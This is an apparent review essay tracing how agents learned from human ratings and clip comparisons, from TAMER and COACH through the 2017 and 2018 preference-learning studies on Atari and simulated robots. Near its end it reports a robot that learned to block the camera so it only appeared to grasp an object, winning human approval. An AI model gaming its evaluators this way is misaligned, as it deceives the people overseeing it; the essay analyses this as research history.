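| Method | Lines cleared at game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
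| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The zeros exaggerate the difference a little, since three of these methods play 100 games or more before they change anything. Still, human ratings produced a passable player within minutes, while the best programs without them eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. Knox and Stone suspected that the agent was limited by the learning rule, or by a reward model too simple to represent what the trainers wanted.

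Mountain Car is a mild case of sparse reward. The task reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top, so every action looks equally bad before the first success. Nineteen people trained agents for three runs of 20 episodes, the first for practice. Knox and Stone compared these agents with Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learned from the task reward, using the same kind of model and carefully tuned settings. The human-trained agents did better for the first five episodes. After that, the version of Sarsa(λ) tuned for 20 episodes performed about as well. Agents with the best five trainers stayed ahead throughout, while those with the worst five did somewhat worse than Sarsa(λ), so the benefit depended on the trainer.

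### Combining ratings with a task reward

The next step was to combine human ratings with the task reward. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, described the task reward as "poor yet flawless", since it defines the goal but gives little guidance along the way, and human ratings as rich but flawed. They took reward models from two of the nineteen Mountain Car trainers, a typical one and the best one, and tried eight ways of combining each model with Sarsa(λ) over 500 episodes.

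The most effective of the eight methods added the predicted human rating to Sarsa(λ)'s estimate of each action's return when choosing an action, but still learned from the task reward alone. Knox and Stone reduced the weight on the human rating by 2% after each episode, so about 13% of it remained after 100 episodes and almost none after 500. Agents trained this way collected more reward over the whole run than Sarsa(λ) alone and performed better at the end. Even after 1,000 episodes, Sarsa(λ) alone didn't match most of the successful combinations.

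The gains depended on how the agent already explored. Sarsa(λ) on its own did best with optimistic starting values, which make every action look attractive until the agent has tried it. Human guidance worked badly with these values because it led the agent to try the approved actions first. Their values then fell to realistic levels, and the disapproved actions, still untested, looked better. The agent had to try those too before it could learn that the trainer was right. With pessimistic starting values, the same guidance helped much more.

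In one of the weaker methods, Knox and Stone used the human model for reward shaping with a potential of the kind Ng and colleagues had described. Each state's potential was the highest rating the model predicted there. This method had less influence than any of the other seven. Knox and Stone suggest that ratings mostly convey which action is better in a given state and little about which states are better, although the trainers may have adapted to an agent that ignored information about states. If ratings do mostly compare actions, a potential discards the useful part of the feedback.

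In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone retested the four best methods on Mountain Car and Cart Pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Two methods beat both Sarsa(λ) and the human model alone on both tasks, over the whole run and at the end of it. One was the adjustment to action choice, and the other let the human model choose the action outright with a probability that shrank over time. Adding the human rating to the task reward, then the usual proposal for combining them, made no significant difference in Cart Pole even at its best setting. Knox and Stone concluded that methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they interfered with the learning of values.

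This is good evidence that human feedback can help by steering exploration. It isn't evidence that feedback helps most when rewards are sparse, because the same two methods also worked in Cart Pole, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up.

Knox and Stone also let a trainer give ratings while Sarsa(λ) was already learning. The program gave its model of the trainer's ratings more influence in situations similar to those the trainer had recently rated, and let that influence fade elsewhere. The combined agents did better on average, but one of the authors did all the training and each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance.

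Knox and Stone's 2010 paper ends by predicting that human ratings will be most useful in tasks that need a lot of exploration before any informative reward arrives, tasks with many tempting second-best solutions, and tasks with a noisy reward. They had not tested a noisy reward, since the reward in Mountain Car is −1 at every step before the goal, with no random error.

### Ratings that depend on what the agent already does

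TAMER assumes that a trainer's rating depends only on the action and the state in which the agent took it. Knox and Stone suspected from the start that this was only roughly true, since trainers seemed to raise their standards as an agent improved. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided some green squares. In the first two episodes the dog behaved badly (straight through the green), acceptably (around the green, by a detour) or well. In the third episode every dog took the detour. The participants rated each step on a slider from −50, a mild electric shock, to 50, praise and treats. The ratings of the first step in the third episode were:

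| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had been bad praised a step, while the rest punished the same step in the same place. A reward model that depends only on the state and the action can't represent this difference. It would treat the difference as label noise, and averaging over more labels would mix together standards that people had changed for a reason.

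MacGlashan and colleagues propose reading a rating as an advantage relative to the agent's current policy π:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

This version of the advantage compares an action with what the agent normally does, whereas the optimal advantage discussed earlier compares it with the best possible behaviour. Suppose the route through the green is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The detour has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always walks through the green, and −4 for a dog that always takes the shortest route. As an agent adopts an action, the advantage of that action shrinks to zero. This fits earlier observations that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, though fatigue could also explain them.

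The fit isn't perfect. A dog that always takes the detour should get 0 for taking it again, but people gave it the lowest mean rating. That rating didn't differ significantly from the good dog's. Perhaps people were also comparing the dog with the behaviour they had in mind. The ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation above 20 in every group.

The algorithm built on this idea, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), drops the reward model. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than usual. In COACH the person replaces the critic. If *f* is the person's feedback and θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, each update is

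$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Positive feedback makes the action just taken more likely in that situation, and negative feedback makes it less likely. COACH isn't RLHF by the narrow definition, for the same reason DPO isn't.

A test on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, exposed a weakness in TAMER. The trainer wanted the robot to stay still whenever a pink ball was in view and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first rewarded staying with a burst of rapid key presses, which added up to a large rating, then trained the response to the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer approved once, and the robot drove off, because the approval had lowered the rating that TAMER predicted for staying. If the model predicts a rating of 5 and the trainer gives 1, the error is −4, so the prediction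 falls. In COACH, by contrast, any approval strengthens the behaviour.

COACH learned all five behaviours that MacGlashan and colleagues tried, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three and failed at the two that the trainer built up from simpler ones. The trainer was a co-author who knew which feedback strategies COACH was designed for, and the results are described without scores. MacGlashan and colleagues also stress that COACH coped with noisy camera images, but this doesn't show whether it can cope with noise in rewards or labels.

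They argued that if the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can behave sub-optimally with three kinds of feedback, including feedback equal to the advantage. They proposed a variant that works episode by episode and proved that it converges for all three.

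### Bowling from the screen alone

None of these agents learned from raw images. TAMER's Tetris agent received column heights, and the TurtleBot's programmers had written filters that picked out the colours of the ball and the cylinder. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network and trained it on the Atari game Bowling, with only the screen image as input.

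Fifteen minutes of key presses is very little data for learning from an input as large as a screen. Before any human took part, Warnell and colleagues used screens from random play to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This reduced the 51,200 numbers in two successive frames to 100. A small network with roughly 2,000 adjustable numbers then learned to predict the trainer's ratings from those 100 numbers. They also stored every rating and reused it many times. Trainers gave feedback about once every 25 steps, and the program made an extra update from the stored ratings every 10 steps.

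Nine people took part. Each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained an agent for 15 minutes, which produced about 1,000 ratings. The average agent overtook the average trainer after 7 minutes and an expert human player after 15. Six of the nine agents beat their trainers and the other three matched theirs. Warnell and colleagues report the agents' results as learning curves, without exact scores.

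Double DQN and A3C, two standard algorithms that learn from the game's score, learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes, but such algorithms need far longer. Published results after days of training are a fairer comparison, and several of those agents scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270. Deep TAMER also did better than the previous best method for the game, which learned from human demonstrations. Another nine people tried to train agents with the original TAMER on the same screens and failed, so human feedback wasn't enough without a better model.

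Bowling is weaker evidence than it seems that human feedback helps when reward is delayed, because much of the useful feedback came about as late as the game's own score. The player positions the ball, releases it, may add spin once, and then waits for the pins. Trainers tended to wait until the pins had fallen before giving feedback, so their ratings came 2 to 4 seconds, or 40 to 80 frames, after the throw. Warnell and colleagues say the standard algorithms failed "probably due to the sparse reward signal", but they didn't test this explanation, and the late ratings they report complicate it.

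Deep TAMER differed from standard algorithms in how it handled the delay. It spread the credit for each rating over the previous four seconds, on the assumption that the rating referred to something in that window. Performance fell when the researchers instead used a distribution of shorter delays suggested in the original work on TAMER. A standard algorithm has no such assumption built in and has to learn the connection between throw and score from experience. Warnell and colleagues' comparisons don't include an informative control, in which the same network would receive the pin count in place of the key presses, with the same window. The experiment shows that people can train an agent quickly in a game where algorithms do poorly, but it doesn't separate the value of human judgement from the value of knowing roughly when the decisive action took place.

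They tested on only one game, because human training sessions are hard to obtain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) similarly extended COACH to agents that learned from raw pixels in Minecraft.

### Asking which run was better

One reason to ask for comparisons instead of ratings is that ratings drift as the agent improves. If a trainer sees both the detour and the route through the green, what the dog did yesterday matters less. Researchers developed preference-based learning for a different reason, to train robots on tasks that an expert could judge but not demonstrate.

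In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had a robot demonstrate a complete run, which an expert ranked against earlier runs. The program learned a score for whole policies from the rankings and used it to search for a better policy, which the robot demonstrated next. They tried the method on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots.

The expert had to watch a whole run to give each answer, so the choice of run mattered. In *APRIL* (2012), Akrour and colleagues had the expert compare each new run with the best so far. To choose the new policy, the program estimated how good the better of the two runs would be for each candidate, averaging over the scoring functions consistent with the expert's past answers. A policy that might be excellent could therefore be worth showing even if it might also be poor, so the method included some exploration. A couple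 of dozen rankings were enough for Mountain Car and for a simulated cancer treatment.

Their 2014 paper, *Programming by Feedback*, also estimated how reliable the person's answers were, which was an early attempt to handle label noise within the learning method. The program again needed few answers, but the tasks were still small. Christiano and colleagues, who followed the same basic approach, describe them as small discrete problems and continuous problems with four degrees of freedom, where the reward could be a weighted sum of hand-written features.

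Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared individual actions. From a given state, their program tried each available action, followed the current policy from there, and ranked the actions by their results. It then learned to predict such rankings in new states. Because the preferences came from simulated outcomes and not from a person, the program sampled states without searching for the most informative question to ask. One of the test problems was again a simulated cancer treatment, where a ranking avoids assigning an arbitrary number to a patient's death.

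Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) came closest to the later method of comparing clips. In their *Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, an expert compared short runs of two policies that began in the same state. The program kept a probability distribution over the policies the expert might have in mind. It chose either pairs of runs on which likely policies disagreed or pairs whose answers were expected to change the distribution most. The method worked on four standard control problems, but the answers came from a simulated expert that followed the same statistical model as the learner, so the results don't show whether it works with people who answer differently.

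### What kept both approaches small

By 2016 no one had used either approach to train an agent on a task as large as those deep reinforcement learning was then handling. This was partly because the models were weighted sums of hand-written features. Such models can be fitted with a few dozen comparisons or a few minutes of key presses, but writing the features requires much of the knowledge that human feedback was meant to supply. The original TAMER failed in Bowling with the same amount of human training that was enough for Deep TAMER, which suggests how much the choice of model mattered.

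The other obstacle was human time. A TAMER agent learns about a situation only if a trainer is watching when it gets there or its model can generalise from a similar one, and no one can watch all the play that deep reinforcement learning needs. Comparing complete runs required less constant attention, but each comparison took as long as the run, and two dozen one-bit answers were too few to fit a network with thousands of parameters. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues addressed both limits by having people compare short clips and using a reward model to score the rest of the agent's practice.

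## Atari games and simulated robots without a score, 2017

Christiano and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind, tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven games for the Atari 2600, a games console from 1977. Each task already had a reward, or score, but the agents never received it and learned only from comparisons. The researchers used the score only to measure how well the agents did.

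### What was new

The 2017 work took its basic approach from Akrour and colleagues and its way of asking questions from Wilson and colleagues, but its tasks were much larger than theirs. Some robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and the game-playing agents learned from screen images.

Because the clips were short, the contractors Christiano and colleagues hired took only three to five seconds on average to answer each comparison. The researchers estimated that they had collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's studies, with less than ten times the human work.

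Wilson's method needed a simulator that could start runs from a chosen state, whereas Christiano and colleagues took clips from wherever the agent was. One clip could therefore look better just because the agent was already in a better position when the clip began. For the games, Christiano's team instructed contractors to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and pick the clip in which better things happened.

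NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, published three reviews of it. One reviewer called the method a trivial extension of earlier ones, another found it incremental, and the third expected it to attract a lot of attention.

### A reward that changes during training

The reward model keeps changing as answers arrive, so the same behaviour may earn a different reward an hour later. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly to favour actions that turned out better than usual. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, adds that these algorithms were on-policy, meaning that they learn only from what the current policy has just done. Rewards assigned by an older reward model therefore don't stay in the data.

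TRPO, the algorithm for the robots, limits how far the policy can move in one update. This limit usually keeps the agent's actions varied enough for it to explore, but it can fail to do so when the reward changes. Christiano and colleagues added an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varied actions. They adjusted no other setting of the two algorithms.

They also had to decide when to ask for labels. Training began with clips from an untrained policy acting at random, which supplied a quarter of the comparisons for the robots and 500 for each game. In the games, the reward model trained on those 500 before the agent learned anything, because an agent that starts with an untrained reward model may settle into bad behaviour and never recover. After that, the program asked questions at a falling rate. For the robots, the rate after *T* steps was proportional to

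$$\frac{2\times10^{6}}{T+2\times10^{6}}$$

so it halved after two million steps and fell to a quarter after six million. This gave the reward model many early labels and saved some for situations that only a better agent would reach. In the games, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that older ones didn't swamp them.

The program asked about the pairs of clips on which three reward models disagreed most. Each model was trained on its own random sample of the answers. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those for which the models' predictions varied most. For example, if the three models gave the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, the program would ask about that pair before one where all three models said 70%. To calculate the agent's reward, the program put the three models' outputs on the same scale and averaged them.

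A programmer who independently reproduced the work, and released the code as *learning from human preferences*, found in early experiments that training succeeded more often with random pairs of clips than with the most uncertain ones. The programmer wondered whether choosing uncertain clips concentrates the labels on strange behaviour and leaves too few for ordinary behaviour.

### Results without the score

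With 700 simulated labels, the robot agents nearly matched agents trained on the task reward on all eight tasks, though their training was less stable. The same number of human labels was usually slightly less effective. Depending on the task, a human label ranged from half as useful as a simulated one to equally useful, except on the Ant task, where human labels did better.

The games were harder. An agent played for 50 million steps, and 5,500 pairs of clips, each 25 steps long, cover at most 275,000 of them, or 0.55%. Christiano and colleagues also hid the on-screen score from the agents, since a network could simply have learned to read it. The results with simulated labels were:

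| Game | Simulated labels compared with training on the game's score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, even with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders | Never equal, though the agent often passed the first level |
| Breakout | Never equal; 20 points, or 50 with enough labels |
| Enduro | Hard to learn, as it was from the score |

On most games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as 5,500 simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300.

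Every result with human labels comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of five runs for the robots and three for the games. Deep reinforcement learning can succeed or fail by chance under identical settings. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes rerunning a job that had successfully trained an agent to move a dot to the centre of a square. Only one of three copies succeeded, although this was the simplest task in the project. The original code may have been more reliable, but one run per game is too few to show how often human labels would lead to the same result.

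### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The researchers also trained behaviours for which no task reward existed. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them, although changes in the scenery disrupted this behaviour. The researchers gave the feedback for these behaviours themselves.

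The simulated robot gained about 70 hours of experience during the hour of feedback for the backflip, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick. Their formula multiplied the robot's backward rotation by a factor that grew with its height and two other measurements. The resulting backflip was less elegant than the one learned from feedback.

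The backflip comparison shows that judging clips can be a quicker way to specify a goal than writing a formula. It doesn't involve a sparse reward, because the hand-written formula also rewarded partial rotation. A reward for completed backflips alone would be sparse, since a robot moving at random will almost never land one. A person can prefer the clip in which the robot tips further backwards, long before it completes a flip.

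### Better than the true reward

With 1,400 simulated labels, the robot agents did slightly better than agents trained on the task reward. This surprised Christiano and colleagues, because the simulated teacher's answers came entirely from that reward. They suggested that the learned reward was perhaps slightly better shaped, because the reward model gives positive rewards to any behaviour that usually comes before high reward.

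One NIPS reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. The reviewer expected simulated labels to do strictly worse than the full reward, since they convey only part of its information.

A learned reward could be better shaped without containing more information. Suppose an agent playing Pong hits the ball and wins the point a second later. The clips last 1.7 seconds, so many of them include both events. For those clips, a reward model that gives 1 for the point and 0 for the hit predicts the same total as one that gives 0.5 for each. Only clips that show one event without the other can distinguish the two models. If training produces the second model, the agent receives some of its reward earlier, which makes it easier to learn which action was responsible.

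In *learning from human preferences*, the programmer noticed that the Pong agent's reward model, trained on simulated labels, seemed to give a small positive reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although the game rewards only points. This was an impression from watching a graph, and the programmer did not test whether the extra rewards made training faster. Such rewards could also teach an agent the wrong behavior, because they need not take the potential-based form that Ng and colleagues proved safe.

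Later work on language models suggests another possibility. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that policy-gradient training is slow when the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks those outputs perfectly. The minimum time for a given improvement scales as the variance of these scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times longer.

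A sparse reward has low variance when success is rare. If an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the variance is about 0.001. A reward that gave 1 to the better half of the attempts and 0 to the rest would have a variance of 0.25. In experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a learned reward can improve a policy more than training on the true reward if the learned reward gives more widely spread scores to the outputs the policy is likely to produce. It is unknown whether this happened with the robots in 2017.

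The difference may also have a more mundane explanation than shaping. In the conference version of their paper, Christiano and colleagues added that it might come from the scale of the rewards or from their use of the entropy bonus. They describe adding this bonus for agents that learned from the reward model, but don't mention adding it for agents that learned from the task reward. If only the first group had it, those agents had extra help with exploration that had nothing to do with preferences.

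Even if better shaping explains the result, we can learn little about sparse rewards from it. The robots' task rewards depended on distances, positions and speeds, so they gave the agent useful information at nearly every step.

### What people could see in Enduro

Enduro is the best evidence from 2017 that human feedback can help with a sparse reward. The player has to overtake other cars, which an agent that steers at random rarely manages. A3C, the standard algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used for comparison, therefore had difficulty learning the game from its score, and their own agents had similar difficulty with simulated labels. With human labels, their agent did better than A3C. The researchers explain that people tended to reward any progress towards passing a car.

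The agent trained on simulated labels and the agent trained on contractors' labels both learned from comparisons of short clips through the same kind of reward model, so neither comparisons nor reward models were enough on their own. The difference was the source of the answers. The simulated teacher used only the score, so it could not recognize progress that had not yet earned points, while the contractors could see the car gaining on the one ahead.

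Knox and colleagues hold that people compare clips by judging the agent's decisions, rather than by adding up the reward in each clip as the standard model assumes. A NIPS reviewer suspected this in 2017 and thought it might explain why comparisons sometimes did better than the true reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) later reported that, with real human preferences, reward functions learned under the decision-based model, called the regret model, led to better performance than those learned under the standard one. The theory can't explain the robots' success with 1,400 simulated labels, because the simulated teacher did add up the task reward in each clip. But it could explain the result in Enduro, where contractors gave credit for progress although they were told to judge only what happened in the clip.

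The size of the benefit is less clear. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) called the Enduro result superhuman in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, but it was only comparable to that of DQN, another standard algorithm, which learns from the game's score. Human labels made up for a weakness in how A3C explored, but DQN could overcome the same difficulty without them. A programmer might also have helped A3C by adding a reward for speed, which the game displays on a speedometer. Christiano and colleagues hid the speedometer from their agents and did not report testing such a reward.

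OpenAI stated the general lesson more firmly than the paper did, saying that human feedback sometimes works better than the normal reward because people shape the reward better than the programmers did. Results from Ant, a four-legged robot that has to run, also support this. Contractors were told to prefer whichever robot was upright, and to consider speed only if both or neither were. With these instructions, human labels did significantly better than simulated ones.

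The task reward for Ant also included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful than people's feedback. The idea of rewarding posture still came from the researchers, who put it in the instructions. A comparison with a simulated teacher given the same priorities would have shown whether human judgement added anything beyond them. Ant's reward isn't sparse, so its success is evidence for shaping in general rather than for human preferences helping with sparse rewards.

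### Games in which people did worse

In Qbert, unlike Enduro, human labels worked worse than simulated ones. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. With simulated labels, the agent eventually did almost as well as when it learned from the score, but with human labels it never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert may be confusing and hard to judge. The simulated labels avoided this problem because they were based on the game's points.

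In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and Space Invaders, where the player shoots enemy ships, even agents trained on simulated labels never did as well as agents trained on the score. The gap seems to come from replacing a frequent, accurate score with a reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons. Human error can't explain it, because the simulated labels contain no mistakes. The reward isn't especially sparse in either game, since each brick or enemy earns points.

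Leike and colleagues wrote that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout, but the 2017 paper describes substantial improvement in Breakout with simulated labels. Leike and colleagues may have been referring to human labels.

None of these games tests simulated labels on a very sparse reward. If neither clip in a pair contains any reward, the simulated teacher labels them equal. Christiano and colleagues note that such ties were fairly common in games with sparse rewards but never a large majority of the data, and that ties are still informative as long as they aren't too common. If the reward were so sparse that only one clip in 100 contained any, about 98% of pairs would be ties, and only about 110 of 5,500 comparisons would show a preference.

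### Allowing for wrong answers

To allow for slips that have nothing to do with the clips, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. Half of those will favour each clip, so the predicted probability becomes

$$\tilde P(1\succ 2)=0.9\,P(1\succ 2)+0.05$$

The model now gives the clip with the lower predicted reward at least a 5% chance of being picked, however large the gap in predicted reward. The table shows the loss from a single label when a person picks that clip. It also shows the label's pull, which is the rate at which the loss would fall if the gap narrowed, and which determines how strongly the label changes the reward model.

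| Gap in predicted reward | Loss, standard formula | Loss, 10% random | Pull, standard formula | Pull, 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

At a gap of 10, the allowance removes almost all of the label's influence, so training in effect ignores it as a mistake. At a gap of 2, where the person might simply disagree with the model's prediction, the label keeps about two-thirds of its influence.

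The allowance for random answers protects a good reward model from occasional labelling mistakes, but it also makes a bad one harder to correct, because the program can't distinguish a wrong label from a wrong model. If the model has become confident about something false, a correct label has little effect on it. The allowance also doesn't protect against mistakes that many people share, because it assumes that random answers favour neither clip.

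Christiano and colleagues say that their changes to the basic method, including the allowance for random answers, helped in early experiments. But they never removed the allowance in their published experiments, which tested the method with one part removed at a time. The programmer behind *learning from human preferences* left it out because he could not see how it would affect the gradients, and still trained agents to play Pong and to keep level with other cars in Enduro. The later open-source library imitation includes the method and offers the allowance as an option, set to zero by default.

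The 2017 results are little help in judging how much label noise the method can withstand. Human labels were often about as useful as a set of simulated labels 40% smaller, but mistakes are only one possible reason. Christiano and colleagues also mention that contractors disagreed with one another and worked at uneven rates, so that labels piled up in narrow parts of the game. They didn't isolate the effect of mistakes by adding errors to the simulated labels. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues studied label noise directly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018).

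None of the experiments tested reward noise, because the researchers didn't add random errors to the task reward.

### Comparisons against scores

Christiano and colleagues also tested whether a learner does better or worse with comparisons than with scores. In one version, the simulated teacher gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number.

For the robots, comparisons worked much better than exact totals, even though a total contains more information. The researchers think this is because the size of the rewards varied widely. Predicting totals requires getting the large numbers right, while predicting comparisons mainly requires getting the order right. In the games, they had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, which removed this difficulty. The two versions performed quite differently from game to game, but neither was consistently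 better.

All the scores in this experiment were exact, so it concerns the scale of rewards, not label noise. The researchers claim that people compare more consistently than they score, but they base this on their experience of giving feedback and report no measurements of it.

Agents also did much worse on the robot tasks when the simulated teacher compared single frames instead of clips, with the same number of labels. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed a while to understand even a very short clip, so shortening it saved little time. The researchers chose the shortest length beyond which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

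### When the labels stop

Collecting all the labels at the start of training caused one of the clearest failures. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any. Its rallies were extremely long and repeated the same sequence of shots.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so a reward model trained on early clips captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses far more points than it wins, so its clips probably show many lost points and few won ones. Leike and colleagues add that, once the feedback stops, the reward model has to predict the reward in situations that nobody has judged. If the prediction is too high, the agent learns to seek out those situations.

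As with the lock, the agent failed because nobody had seen the later stages. Label noise did not cause the failure, since the simulated teacher in this experiment made no mistakes. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to continue while the agent learns.

Fresh labels don't help if the people giving them can't see what went wrong. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object, and the people watching approved. More labels from the same camera angle would have reinforced this behavior. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let people judge how far the hand was from the object.

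## Atari games that are hard to explore, 2018

In the 2017 games, an agent trained from scratch scored often enough for many comparisons to be informative. Ibarz and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI, three of whom had worked on the 2017 study, kept six of those games and added Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero, where points are much harder to find. Their study is the most direct early test of whether learning from comparisons works when rewards are sparse.

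Montezuma's Revenge is the best known of the three. The player guides a character through the rooms of an underground temple and earns no points until the character reaches an object such as a key. Many wrong moves are fatal. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) still counts it among the most challenging tests of exploration in the standard collection of Atari games. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), most methods that reward an agent for finding something new or surprising score no points in it.

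### Adding an expert's play

Ibarz and colleagues saw two weaknesses in learning from comparisons alone. An agent that explores at random reaches few kinds of situation, so its clips are too alike for people to tell it much. Comparisons are also a slow way to communicate, at a few hundred bits per hour. The researchers therefore added demonstrations, recordings of an expert game tester playing each game, and compared four kinds of agent:

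- One only imitated the expert.
- One learned only from comparisons, as in 2017.
- One started by imitating the expert and then learned from comparisons as well.
- One did the same with extra labels that cost no human time. The program paired each of the agent's first clips with a random clip of the expert and recorded the expert's clip as better.

Each agent played for 50 million steps. Those that learned from comparisons received 6,800 labels, or half, a quarter or a sixth as many. A simulated teacher supplied most of the labels. Contractors labelled clips only for agents of the third kind.

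With demonstrations, training went as follows:

1. The policy learned to copy the expert.
2. The agent played, the teacher compared 500 pairs of clips from its play, and the reward model trained on the answers.
3. The policy trained on the expert's recordings again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
4. The agent played 100,000 steps, the teacher compared some new clips, and the reward model trained again. This step repeated 500 times.

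The learning algorithm was a version of DQN, which estimates the return from each action and learns from a store of past experience. Stored rewards go out of date when the reward model changes, so the program recalculated them each time it reused an experience. The expert's play stayed in the store permanently, and an extra term in the loss kept the estimated value of the expert's actions above that of the alternatives. The agent explored by taking random actions 10% of the time at first and 1% after its first 100,000 steps.

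### No progress from comparisons alone

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned only from comparisons made no progress. In Hero, giving them more labels didn't help.

The failure sustains itself because an agent that rarely scores produces clips without points, and the simulated teacher labels any two such clips as equal. Ibarz and colleagues found a high proportion of these ties in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. A reward model can fit a tie perfectly by giving every screen the same reward, so ties don't train it to favour any direction. The agent keeps wandering near the start, and the next clips come from there too.

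All the agents without demonstrations learned from the simulated teacher, which compared clips by their game score and so couldn't recognise progress that hadn't yet earned points. A person might have preferred a clip in which the character was getting closer to the key. The experiment therefore shows that converting a sparse score into comparisons leaves it sparse, but not whether human judgement could have guided an agent from scratch. People, too, could have judged only the rooms that the agent reached.

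A conference reviewer of the work by Ibarz and colleagues raised another concern, that the simulated teacher's answers might just help the agent reconstruct the game's score. That would weaken the case for using the method on tasks that have no score.

Comparisons also lose information about rewards that are rare but large. A choice between clips worth 10 and 11 points produces the same label as a choice between clips worth 10 and 100. Inconsistency in human choices can indicate the size of the gap, but this teacher was perfectly consistent. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the labels did not show how much more the player earns by collecting divers and bringing them to the surface than by shooting enemies. The agent never learned to resurface. Ibarz and colleagues also attribute this to their removal of the signal that a game had ended, since the agent gained more by staying down and shooting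 than it lost from the small penalty that replaced the signal.

### Twenty minutes of expert play

Demonstrations made a large difference in all three hard games. The five recordings of Montezuma's Revenge last about 20 minutes in total. The 6,800 comparisons that had achieved nothing on their own would take a person nine hours at the researchers' rate of 750 an hour. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, was enough to improve results significantly.

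The table compares the expert with two agents that had the same demonstrations. One learned from simulated comparisons and the automatic labels, and the other learned from the game's score.

| Game | Expert's average | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |

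In Montezuma's Revenge, both agents scored far below the expert, so the learned reward accounts for only a small part of the gap. The agent trained with comparisons reached about two-thirds of the other agent's score, although the teacher had judged less than 1% of its play.

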